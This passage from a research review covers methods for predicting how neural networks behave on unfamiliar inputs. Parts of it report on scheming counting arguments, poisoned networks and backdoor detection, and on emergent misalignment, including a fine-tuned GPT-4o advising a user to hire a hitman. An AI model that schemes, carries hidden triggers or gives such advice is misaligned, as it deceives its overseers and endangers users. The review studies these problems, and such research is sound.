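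The two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten for the most common functions. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both cases. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of the training runs. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other small networks and datasets and for several variants of SGD. The functions found with the fixed-kernel theory described in the previous section covered only 65.8% of the training runs.

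This result is strong because the prediction used no training runs and the researchers checked it against a million of them. But all the test images came from the same source as the training images, where the average error was below 2%. The method could in principle use images from another source, where the functions would differ more. It would also have to work for networks of ordinary width that learn new internal features. Fine-tuning a model like BERT doesn't start from random weights, so the share of the whole weight space may matter less than the share near the pretrained weights.

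### Measuring the volume around one network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, developed a method that works on larger networks. Starting from one trained network, it estimates the local volume, which is the probability that randomly drawn weights would land in the surrounding region where behaviour is nearly the same. Behaviour counts as nearly the same if the average KL divergence from the original network's outputs is below a small limit, usually 0.01.

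To measure the region, the program chooses a random direction in weight space and finds how far it can move the weights before the divergence exceeds the limit. With n weights, the ordinary volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ, where r is this distance. (The full method also allows for the Gaussian distribution of the starting weights.)

A few long directions can contribute nearly all of the volume, which makes it hard to estimate from a sample. Suppose n is 100 and the distance is 1 in 99% of directions and 2 in the rest. The average of rⁿ is about 10²⁸, but a sample of 50 directions has a 60% chance of missing every long one, which gives an estimate of 1. Real networks have millions of weights, and simple estimates can be too low by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error with importance sampling, using information from training to choose directions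 in which the weights have little effect. Since large overestimates are very unlikely, they treat a higher estimate as a better one.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability was about 1 in 10^360,000,000. The researchers also compared an ordinary image classifier with a "poisoned" one, trained to do well on its training images and badly on others. The poisoned network had the smaller local volume, as the proposal predicts. It was smaller even when they measured behaviour only on training images, where the two networks did equally well.

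This evidence is much weaker than Mingard and colleagues' result. Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge that nobody knows how close the volume estimates are to the true values, and they didn't measure how often training finds each network. They suggest estimating the volume of starting weights that lead to a given result, which would be a more direct test. They hope that local volume will help to detect backdoors, but the method measures behaviour on a chosen set of inputs, so, like sampling, it can miss a trigger that isn't among them.

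### Counting arguments

People often argue informally, without these calculations, that training will probably produce a network that misbehaves, because many functions fit the training data and most of them misbehave on other inputs. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, discusses a version about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training to gain power later. In the strict form, only a few goals would make a model behave well sincerely, but a schemer could have almost any goal, so we should expect a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" form, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless there is some reason training would avoid it.

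Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so nearly every function that fits the 992 gets nearly all the others wrong. Yet networks trained this way do generalise to new problems. Poisoned networks prove that bad solutions exist, but ordinary training is not equally likely to produce every solution.

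Their main objection is that a count means nothing until somebody decides how much weight to give each possibility. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a later online post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle.

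Defenders of counting arguments reply that engineers spent decades finding methods that avoid overfitting, so today's success doesn't show that the old worry was unreasonable, and that nobody has yet done the same for scheming. They also argue that friendly goals would be rare under almost any weighting that doesn't already contain detailed information about human values. The post's author answers with an analogy from biology. Very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but it isn't hard for a selection process to produce legs. The author still accepts counting arguments as some evidence, but thinks they are weaker the less they resemble real training.

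The seed experiments support the premise that training data don't determine a network's behaviour on other inputs, and they do so with functions that training actually finds. Belrose and Pope's addition example concerns new problems of the same kind as those in training, where separate runs usually agree too. Belrose and Pope also cite linear trends across models, which a later section covers, but these trends don't explain why McCoy and colleagues' runs differed so much on HANS when their ordinary test scores were almost equal.

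The same experiments are evidence against giving every function equal weight. All 100 runs scored above 90% on most kinds of HANS example where the shortcuts give the right answer, and many scored far below 50% where word overlap gives the wrong one. Random answers would have scored close to 50% in every category. Yang and Park did find that most runs failed on mixed questions, but they had to measure the runs to learn this, because nobody could have calculated it by counting functions. Their models also failed by giving inaccurate angles, which is very different from pursuing a hidden goal.

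### A result that researchers did not expect

Researchers also make informal forecasts about particular kinds of training, and one of these was badly wrong. In February 2025, researchers reported that training a language model to write insecure code had made it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, which they call emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reviews the finding and adds new experiments.

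The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, it advised a user who was tired of her husband to hire a hitman. After the same fine-tuning, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time.

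In two control experiments, training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the apparent intention behind the code. The effect was stronger when the test questions asked for answers in a format that resembled the training data.

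The rates depend on the questions and the scoring. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 for alignment. On a broader set of 168 questions, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports rates of 5.9% and 4.5% after fine-tuning on harmless but unusual preferences. A rate of a few percent is therefore not good evidence that harmful training data caused the misalignment. The 20% rate for GPT-4o is stronger evidence, because its controls showed nothing similar.

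Owain Evans, who supervised the work, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the team had run a small survey before revealing the result, and that the respondents had not predicted it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also describes the result as highly unexpected by the experts surveyed. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* says its authors know of nobody who had predicted this type of behaviour.

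This is only one failed forecast, and it became famous because it was surprising. Correct guesses about fine-tuning attract less attention, so we can't infer from this case how often informal forecasts fail. But the error was large, and it concerned ordinary questions anyone could have asked the model. A simple count of functions wouldn't have predicted the result either, since most functions that fit the insecure code would produce nonsense elsewhere rather than coherent malicious advice.

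The cause also seems to differ from the chance variation between BERT runs. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 learning schedules on one model and one narrow task. None gave clearly better alignment with an equal or lower training loss, so there was no sign of a harmless solution that another schedule would have found. They also used the model's internal activations on the test questions, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, to partly predict how aligned its answer to each question would be afterwards.

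## Predicting behaviour from a network's internal mechanisms

Training networks repeatedly on the same data can show that more than one rule fits the data, but not which rule a particular network learned. Researchers have tried to identify that rule by examining how the network computes its answers. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a good explanation of a network should predict its failures on new inputs, and a few experiments have tested this directly.

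### Attention patterns that predict a rule

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses "true" or "false". Every "true" training example had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, while every "false" example had unequal numbers. A network could so label all the training data correctly either by counting or by checking the nesting. The two rules disagree on a string such as "())(", which has two parentheses of each kind but isn't properly nested. All the networks scored at least 99% on familiar strings. On 1,000 unfamiliar strings where the rules disagree, some networks always answered "true", a few always answered "false", and many fell in between.

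To check the nesting, a network must detect any position where the closing parentheses so far outnumber the opening ones. In "())(" this happens at the third symbol. Transformers combine information from different positions through attention heads, which each assign a weight to every earlier position. Li and colleagues looked for heads whose weights separated the faulty positions from the others, and called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both kinds.

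Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled most of the unfamiliar strings "false", as the nesting rule requires. However, 32% of the networks that labelled most of these strings "false" had no hierarchical head. Li and colleagues also measured AUC-ROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect predictor. On networks held out from the fitting, using the presence of a hierarchical head as the predictor gave an AUC-ROC of 0.85.

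Predictions from three training settings (depth, width and the penalty on large weights) scored 0.95 on the same test, so there was no need to look inside the networks. But when the fitting data lacked the held-out networks' combination of depth and penalty, predictions from the settings scored only 0.54, while those from the heads still scored 0.73. The internal evidence was most useful when there were no similar networks to compare.

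The relation was weaker in a second experiment, with 79 small language models that turned English statements into questions. Two rules could explain the training sentences equally well. One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary. For "the boy who can swim will run", only the second rule gives a grammatical question. About 76% of the 59 models with a relevant attention head mostly followed the second rule, compared with about 40% of the 20 models without one.

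Li and colleagues then tested whether the heads in the parenthesis networks carried out the nesting rule. They removed the heads' attention patterns by making all the attention weights equal. After this change, networks whose heads favoured the faulty positions in unfamiliar strings followed the nesting rule less closely, as expected. Networks whose heads favoured the other positions followed it more closely, so those heads had been reducing how closely the networks followed the rule. Yet both kinds of head were more common in networks that followed the rule. In the question models, removing the heads made almost no difference.

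A feature can predict a rule without causing it if the training that produces the rule also produces the feature as a side effect. Li and colleagues compare this to genetics, where red hair is linked to a person's response to painkillers, but dyeing the hair would not change the response. A reliable association is enough for prediction. But we can only learn that an association is reliable by training many networks and testing them on unfamiliar inputs, which nobody can do for a single large language model.

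### Checking whether the usual mechanism is in use

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, looked for features that cause a model's correct answers, in order to predict whether each answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, was right. Such predictions are useful even after the model has answered, because the user often doesn't know the correct answer.

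They used five tasks:

- Given a short story that mentions one person twice and another once, name the person mentioned once.
- Decide whether a price lies between two others.
- Name the country that a city is in.
- Answer multiple-choice exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU.
- Obey an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books when asked where a passage comes from.

Each task had two kinds of shift, both made by changing details that should not affect the correct answer. Examples include replacing American names with Chinese ones, changing the currency symbol, adding typing errors, and adding a fifth exam option stating that the correct answer was A. These changes lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points.

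The name task shows how the methods work. Suppose Anna and Tom were at the library and Tom gave a book to someone. The correct answer is Anna. Earlier research had found that language models solve such problems in two steps, first identifying whether the unrepeated name came first or second, then copying the name from that position. Huang and colleagues located the intermediate result, which they call the position variable, by copying some of the model's internal values from one story to another, using pairs that the model had answered correctly. A program searched for the values that transferred only the position and found them in layers 9 to 12, at the second mention of the repeated name.

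Counterfactual simulation then tests whether the model is using this variable on a new input:

1. Run the model on the new story, in which Li Bai and Du Fu are at the library and Li Bai gives away a book. The correct answer is Du Fu, the second name.
2. Copy the position variable from this run into a run on the familiar story about Anna and Tom.
3. Check the answer. If the variable contains "second", the model should now answer Tom instead of Anna.
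4. Repeat this with other familiar stories. The score is the share of runs that give the expected answer, and a high score predicts that the model answered the new story correctly.

If the model had reached "Du Fu" by chance, the copied values would not reliably produce "Tom", and the score would be low.

The expected position can come either from the new story or from the model's answer to it. Working it out from the story means solving the task, which doesn't help if nobody knows the answer. Taking it from the model's answer avoids this problem, but would miss a model that calculates the wrong position and then uses it consistently.

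Value probing takes less compute because it needs no extra runs. It trains a simple classifier to read "first" or "second" from the position variable. The method predicts that the model's answer is correct if the classifier gives either value a probability near 100%, and wrong if it gives each a probability near 50%.

### Scores before and after the shift

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two common alternatives. The first, output confidence, is the probability the model gave its own answer. The second, an ordinary probe, is a classifier trained on right and wrong answers. It uses the internal values at the end of the prompt, regardless of their role in the model's computation. Half the answers in each test set were correct. AUC-ROC is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. The table gives each method's AUC-ROC on familiar inputs and on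 seven of the ten shifts.

| Task | Output confidence (best version) | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, familiar | 0.94 | 0.82 | >0.99 | 0.80 |
| Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | >0.99 | 0.61 |
| Prices, familiar | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| New currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Countries, familiar | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
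| Prompt in another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Example cities all in one country | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Exam questions, familiar | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Misleading fifth option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Harry Potter, familiar | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Rephrased question | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Counterfactual simulation scored best on eight of the ten shifts. Its advantage was largest on the name and price tasks, where researchers knew the mechanism well. It was small on exam questions, which cover 57 subjects that share little except their format. The only mechanism available for those questions selects an option by its position, which does not show whether the model understands the question.

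Output confidence did better on the longer Harry Potter passages. But the table shows the best of four ways of calculating confidence, and a user would not know in advance which to choose. The one that scored 0.93 on the longer passages scored only 0.49 on the rephrased question.

The advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence also grew with the size of the shift. In one version of the country task, the prompt contained two example cities from the same country. When the examples were in Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and both confidence and counterfactual simulation scored 0.93. When they were in Suriname, the model was right 72% of the time and confidence scored 0.74, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93.

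Value probing was much less consistent. It beat confidence on prices with typing errors (0.87 against 0.78) and on rephrased name stories (0.81 against 0.65), but was far worse on the country task.

The clearest evidence that causal role matters is that the ordinary probe scored higher when Huang and colleagues trained it on the values at the location of the causal variable instead of those at the end of the prompt. The type of classifier and the labels stayed the same. The score rose from 0.61 to 0.81 on Chinese names, from 0.44 to 0.67 on rephrased name stories, and from 0.81 to 0.91 on the country task in another language. This comparison wasn't possible on the exam and Harry Potter tasks, because the causal variable was already at the end of the prompt.

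### A test on computer programs

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tests both methods on a less artificial task. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then answered yes or no when asked whether each was correct. These answers were right only 57% to 74% of the time, giving correct and incorrect programs equal weight, so it would be useful to know which to trust.

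One shift was to a different programming language. For Qwen3-Coder, the average score of an ordinary probe fell from 0.76 to 0.67, while those of counterfactual simulation and value probing fell from 0.76 to 0.73. The score for output confidence stayed at 0.64. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best alternative.

The other shift was from programming puzzles to practical tasks that use software libraries. For Qwen3-Coder, all the trained methods did slightly worse than guessing, with scores between 0.45 and 0.49. In the opposite direction, the causal methods reached 0.68 and 0.70, but confidence scored 0.67 without any training.

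Campos and colleagues also found that internal values can control a model's answer without predicting whether it is correct. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the values that the search found changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time. But under the language shift, those values predicted correctness no better than randomly chosen values. A successful intervention therefore does not by itself show that a mechanism will be useful for prediction.

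Much of what the predictors detected was the difficulty of the problem. In a related test, which predicted whether the program itself was correct, probes that read Qwen3-Coder's internal values scored 0.89 on familiar languages, whether they read them before the model had written any code or after it had seen the finished program. When ranking several programs written for the same problem in a new language, the methods scored only 0.58 to 0.64. They could help a developer decide which problems need more testing, but not which of several programs to use.

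### Error predictors in new domains

The accuracy of other methods for predicting errors from internal values also depends heavily on the test data. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) mapped which internal features influenced each step of a model's written reasoning, then trained a classifier to recognise faulty steps from the shape of these maps. It scored 0.92 on arithmetic, compared with 0.76 for the best alternative. The same classifier scored 0.57 on school word problems, lower than the 0.63 scored by a simple measure based on the model's outputs. A classifier trained on word problems scored 0.46 on logical expressions.

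The maps did contain information about what caused some errors. In one example, the model multiplied too early, and Zhao and colleagues corrected the error by switching off a feature associated with multiplication. But an error in logic has a different cause, so a classifier trained on arithmetic may not recognise it. Training on all three kinds of problem restored most of the accuracy, but the classifier was then no longer being tested on a new kind of problem.

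*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports an even larger drop. Probes that detected unanswerable questions scored about 0.995 on their own dataset and between 0.46 and 0.57 on another, where the questions were unanswerable for a different reason. Probes transferred much better between two sets of maths problems, scoring 0.77 to 0.97 in all six models. Similarly, *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found that a probe trained on either school or olympiad maths worked well on the other.

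How well probes work on new datasets depends partly on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with always guessing the more common label. On new datasets, probes for a Llama model kept 81% of their advantage over this guess, but probes for Gemma and Qwen models did worse than the guess on average.

Partial transfer seems common. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes on 600 pairs of reasoning tasks, and they beat chance on 587. For the Llama model, though, the average score was only 0.71 between tasks of the same type and 0.65 between tasks of different types. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models contain some signals of truth that apply widely and others that apply in only one domain. Training a probe on a single dataset cannot separate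 the two kinds. The paper cites an earlier finding that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while training on more than 40 varied datasets gave good transfer.

In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) improved detection on familiar data by adding a few trainable values to the model's input, but still found transfer between very different datasets difficult. Probes may transfer poorly partly because they learn superficial patterns in the questions, an explanation that *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites from earlier work.

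### When a different mechanism takes over

Researchers must find a mechanism before they can use it for prediction. Huang and colleagues relied on mechanisms that other researchers had already proposed and checked. A partial account was enough to help on the country task. This is encouraging, because ARC could not fully explain a network with 432 parameters. But a partial account may add little, as the results on the exam questions show, and most of what people ask language models is more like an exam question than the name task.

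An explanation that is correct for familiar inputs can also fail on unfamiliar ones. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 18 single-layer networks labelled unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone. They cannot have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the "false" ones. The researchers suspect that the networks learned the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. Even among the hierarchical heads, a quarter of the most common type switched to a different pattern on unfamiliar strings.

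Experiments on familiar inputs may not reveal this. When Li and colleagues made all the attention weights equal, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but behaviour on unfamiliar strings often changed a lot. Similar evidence comes from image classifiers. *Certified Circuits* (2026) identified the parts of a network that mattered for each class, then repeated the search on shifted images. On one dataset of anomalous images, the overlap between the two sets of parts varied greatly between classes.

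*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses such changes as a predictor. Its score is high when a classifier uses similar internal pathways for the same class in different styles of image, such as photographs and sketches, and different pathways for different classes. Across 48 classifiers, the ranking by this score correlated at 0.88 with the ranking by shifted accuracy, compared with 0.58 for a standard measure of similarity between internal values. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the predicted ranking approaches the true one as the number of sampled image styles grows. The proof assumes that classifiers with higher shifted accuracy always have higher scores, which they support only with experiments. The score only ranks classifiers, so it can't show whether the best one is good enough to use.

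A method for predicting individual errors can have a high AUC-ROC score and still raise many false alarms, because the score measures how well the method ranks answers. Zhao and colleagues' arithmetic classifier scored 0.92, but a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps would also flag 37% of the correct ones. Choosing a threshold for a new domain requires examples from that domain with known answers.

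Nearly all these tests also concern whether a short answer is right or wrong. Counterfactual simulation can indicate that a model has stopped using its usual mechanism, but not what it will do instead. Researchers could study the mechanism behind the good behaviour today of Hilton's hypothetical model that misbehaves in 2032. They might then notice when a convincing input from 2032 switched that mechanism off, but they would need such an input to run the test.

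## Predicting accuracy on shifted data by comparing many models

A developer can estimate a network's accuracy on shifted data by comparing it with other networks, even without knowing how it reaches its answers. If many earlier classifiers all lost accuracy in a regular way when the test photographs changed, the next classifier will probably follow the same pattern. Researchers have found such patterns for many shifts, and some of the resulting methods need no labelled data from the new source. Most of the methods predict average accuracy, not which answers will be wrong.

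### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared more than 3,000 models. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from the training source (familiar accuracy) and on shifted data (shifted accuracy). They applied a probit transform to both accuracies and plotted each model as a point, with one accuracy on each axis. For many shifts, the points lay close to a single line.

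The probit of an accuracy p is the number z for which a standard normal variable falls below z with probability p. The probit of 50% is 0, that of 90% is 1.28 and that of 99% is 2.33. The transform stretches the scale near 100%, where each further percentage point is harder to gain. The prediction is then

probit(shifted accuracy) = a × probit(familiar accuracy) + b,

where a is the slope of the line and b its intercept.

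Suppose a = 0.9 and b = −0.5. A familiar accuracy of 90% has a probit of 1.28, and 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.65, which corresponds to a shifted accuracy of about 74%. On the same line, a model with 80% familiar accuracy would fall to 60%, and one with 95% would fall to 84%.

The table shows how well a line fitted some of the shifts. R² is the share of the variation in transformed shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

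| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs, collected in much the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | New photographs, collected in much the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region of the world | 162 | 0.984 |
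| Wildlife cameras (models pretrained on ImageNet) | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras (models trained from scratch) | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

If the transformed accuracies on shifted data have a standard deviation of 0.7, the typical prediction error for a model near 74% accuracy is about 2 percentage points when R² is 0.99 and about 15 points when R² is 0.54.

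The best of these predictions are much more precise than the bounds from older theory. Under those bounds, a model's accuracy on familiar and shifted data can differ by at most a measure of the distance between the two sources. If that distance is 0.3, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data could score anywhere from 60% to 100% on shifted data.

Changing a model's design, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source usually moved it along the line rather than off it. Even old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the answers of the most similar training examples, fell on the same line as modern networks. A developer could therefore fit the line to small models that take little compute to train, then use it to predict how accurate a better model would be on the shifted data before building it.

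Pretraining on other data can break this pattern. ImageNet models that Miller and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 fell on the usual line, but those fine-tuned on wildlife photographs followed a different line from models trained from scratch. Models that classified the CIFAR-10 photographs without fine-tuning also fell off the usual line.

### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues offer an explanation for a simple case. Suppose the inputs from two classes follow Gaussian distributions centred at μ and −μ, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier classifies each input by its position along one direction, given by a unit vector θ. Its accuracy is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below θ·μ/σ, so the probit of its accuracy is exactly θ·μ/σ.

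Now let the shift multiply μ by α, multiply the spread by γ, and add β times a random direction Δ to the centre. The new probit is

(α/γ)(θ·μ/σ) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ).

The first term is the old probit times α/γ, and α/γ is the same for every classifier. The second term is small when inputs have many dimensions, because a random direction is then almost perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand. With 10,000 dimensions, θ·Δ is typically about 0.01. All the classifiers therefore lie close to one line, whichever direction each uses.

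The argument fails if Δ is related to θ. This happens when an adversary chooses the shift to defeat particular models, and it can happen when the pretraining data contain information about the shift. The argument also fails if the shift adds noise whose covariance has a different shape from that of the data. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. The linear fit had an R² of 0.44 when they added equal, independent noise to every pixel, and 0.93 when they gave the noise the same covariance as the photographs. This supports the explanation, although the theory covers only linear classifiers with two classes.

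Some shifts had no useful line. In one dataset, classifiers check tissue samples for tumours, and the shifted samples come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95% familiar accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on that hospital's samples. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. A line also can't distinguish between models with equal familiar accuracy, such as McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs.

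### Replacing correct answers with agreement

Fitting the accuracy line requires correct answers for the shifted inputs, and anyone who has those can test a finished model directly. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate the line without them. Their simpler method, ALine-S, has four steps:

1. Take several networks trained for the same task and measure the familiar accuracy of each.
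2. For every pair of networks, measure how often the two give the same answer, on familiar inputs and again on shifted inputs.
3. Apply the probit transform to these agreement rates and fit a line to them.
4. Use the slope and intercept of the agreement line to convert each network's familiar accuracy into a shifted accuracy.

For example, suppose one pair of networks agrees on 90% of familiar inputs and 74% of shifted ones, and another pair agrees on 80% and 60%. On a probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of about 0.9 and an intercept of about −0.5. A network with 95% accuracy on familiar inputs should then score about 84% on the shifted ones, and this estimate requires no labels for the shifted inputs.

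The method works only if the agreement line matches the accuracy line, and there is no obvious reason why it should. Baek and colleagues found that the lines matched whenever the accuracy line fit well. On one reproduction of CIFAR-10, the slopes were 0.842 for accuracy and 0.857 for agreement, and the intercepts were −0.216 and −0.205. The lines also matched for pairs of networks with different designs and for pairs with low accuracy. They didn't match for other kinds of model, such as random forests, which followed the usual accuracy line but had a different agreement line.

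A more accurate version, ALine-D, also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the shifted inputs. If two networks lie on the common line, the average of their shifted probits equals

probit(shifted agreement) + a × (average familiar probit − probit(familiar agreement)).

Suppose a = 0.9 and both networks have 90% familiar accuracy. If they agree on 88% of familiar inputs and 70% of shifted ones, the formula gives 0.52 + 0.9 × (1.28 − 1.175) = 0.62, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 73%. Each pair of networks gives one such equation. Three networks form three pairs, just enough to solve for the three unknown accuracies. With more networks, ALine-D finds the best overall fit.

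The networks can all come from a single training run. Baek and colleagues also used copies of one network saved at different points in its training. The average error was 2.2 percentage points on the CIFAR-10 reproduction and 3.6 on a similar reproduction of ImageNet.

Agreement can also be used to tell when the method is likely to fail. On the tumour samples, accuracy had no clear linear trend (R² = 0.26), and neither did agreement (R² = 0.23). A user could see that agreement had no trend without knowing the correct answers, and would then have reason to distrust the estimate.

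### Counting confident answers

A single network's confidence can be used to estimate its accuracy on shifted data. The simplest method takes the network's average confidence on the shifted inputs as its accuracy, but networks are often too confident. Another method, difference of confidences, subtracts the fall in average confidence from the network's accuracy on familiar data. If that accuracy was 90% and average confidence falls from 95% to 85%, the estimate is 80%.

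*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates accuracy as the fraction of answers whose confidence exceeds a threshold. Suppose a network answers 900 of 1,000 familiar test inputs correctly. The user chooses the threshold that exactly 900 of the 1,000 answers exceed, say 0.7. If 3,700 of the network's answers to 5,000 shifted inputs have confidence above 0.7, its estimated accuracy on the shifted inputs is 74%.

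The 900 answers above the threshold are not necessarily the 900 correct ones, since some high-confidence answers are wrong and some low-confidence answers are right. The method requires only that, after the shift, the number of wrong answers above the threshold still equals the number of correct answers below it.

Garg and colleagues prove that this works in a simple model that resembles the bird photographs. Suppose the background is misleading in 10% of familiar photographs, and the classifier gets half of those wrong and all the others right. Its error rate is 5%, so 5% of the photographs fall below the threshold, and in this model all of them have misleading backgrounds. If the shift raises the share of misleading backgrounds to 30%, the error rate and the share below the threshold both triple to 15%, and the estimate is still correct. The estimate can be wrong if the birds change too.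 Garg and colleagues show that it can be too high if the most clear-cut examples of each class disappear.

### How large the errors are

Baek and colleagues compared these methods on the same networks. The table gives the average error in percentage points. In the last column, the estimate of accuracy is simply the share of shifted inputs on which two networks agree.

| Shifted test data | ALine-D | ATC | Difference of confidences | Average confidence | Plain agreement |
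|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 reproduction (CIFAR-10.1) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet reproduction | 2.1 | 1.1 | 11.5 | 66.2 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| Tumour samples (no clear line) | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.6 | 13.3 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras (weak line) | 5.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 7.4 |

ALine-D and ATC estimates were usually within about two points of the true accuracy where the accuracy line fit well. ATC did worse on networks with low shifted accuracy, while ALine-D was about equally accurate for good and bad networks. On the tumour samples, even the best method was off by more than five points on average.

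ATC also performed poorly when the shift introduced new kinds of object within a familiar class, such as dog breeds missing from the training data. On four such datasets, its best version had average errors of 6.6 to 18.3 points. Garg and colleagues' other methods did worse.

A larger comparison suggests that these tables overstate how well the estimators work. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten estimators, including ATC and an agreement method, on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. It measured how well each estimator ranked the models by their accuracy on the shifted data. Most estimators did well on artificial damage such as blur and noise, which earlier papers had mostly used for testing. They generally failed on natural shifts, such as new places, backgrounds or groups of people.

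Part of the difference may come from the measure. An estimate that is off by two points can still rank two models in the wrong order if their true accuracies differ by only one point. But choosing between similar models is one of the main uses of these methods, so the poor rankings are also a practical problem.

An error of one or two points in predicted accuracy is also far too large for estimating rare failures. If a network's failure rate rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, its accuracy falls by only about 0.1 percentage points.

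### Why unlabelled inputs are not enough

No method can estimate accuracy on shifted data from unlabelled inputs alone, however many there are. Garg and colleagues prove that, even with perfect knowledge of the training distribution and the new inputs, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only if an assumption about the shift fixes the correct answers for the new inputs. Without such an assumption, the same inputs could have different correct answers, and any method that returns one number for those inputs must be wrong for at least one of the possibilities.

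This can happen even when both possibilities are ordinary. Suppose half the patients at one hospital have a disease that causes fever in 90% of ill patients, while 30% of the others also have a fever. A classifier that diagnoses the disease exactly when a patient has a fever is right 80% of the time. At a second hospital, 84% of patients have a fever, compared with 60% at the first, and nobody yet knows which patients are ill.

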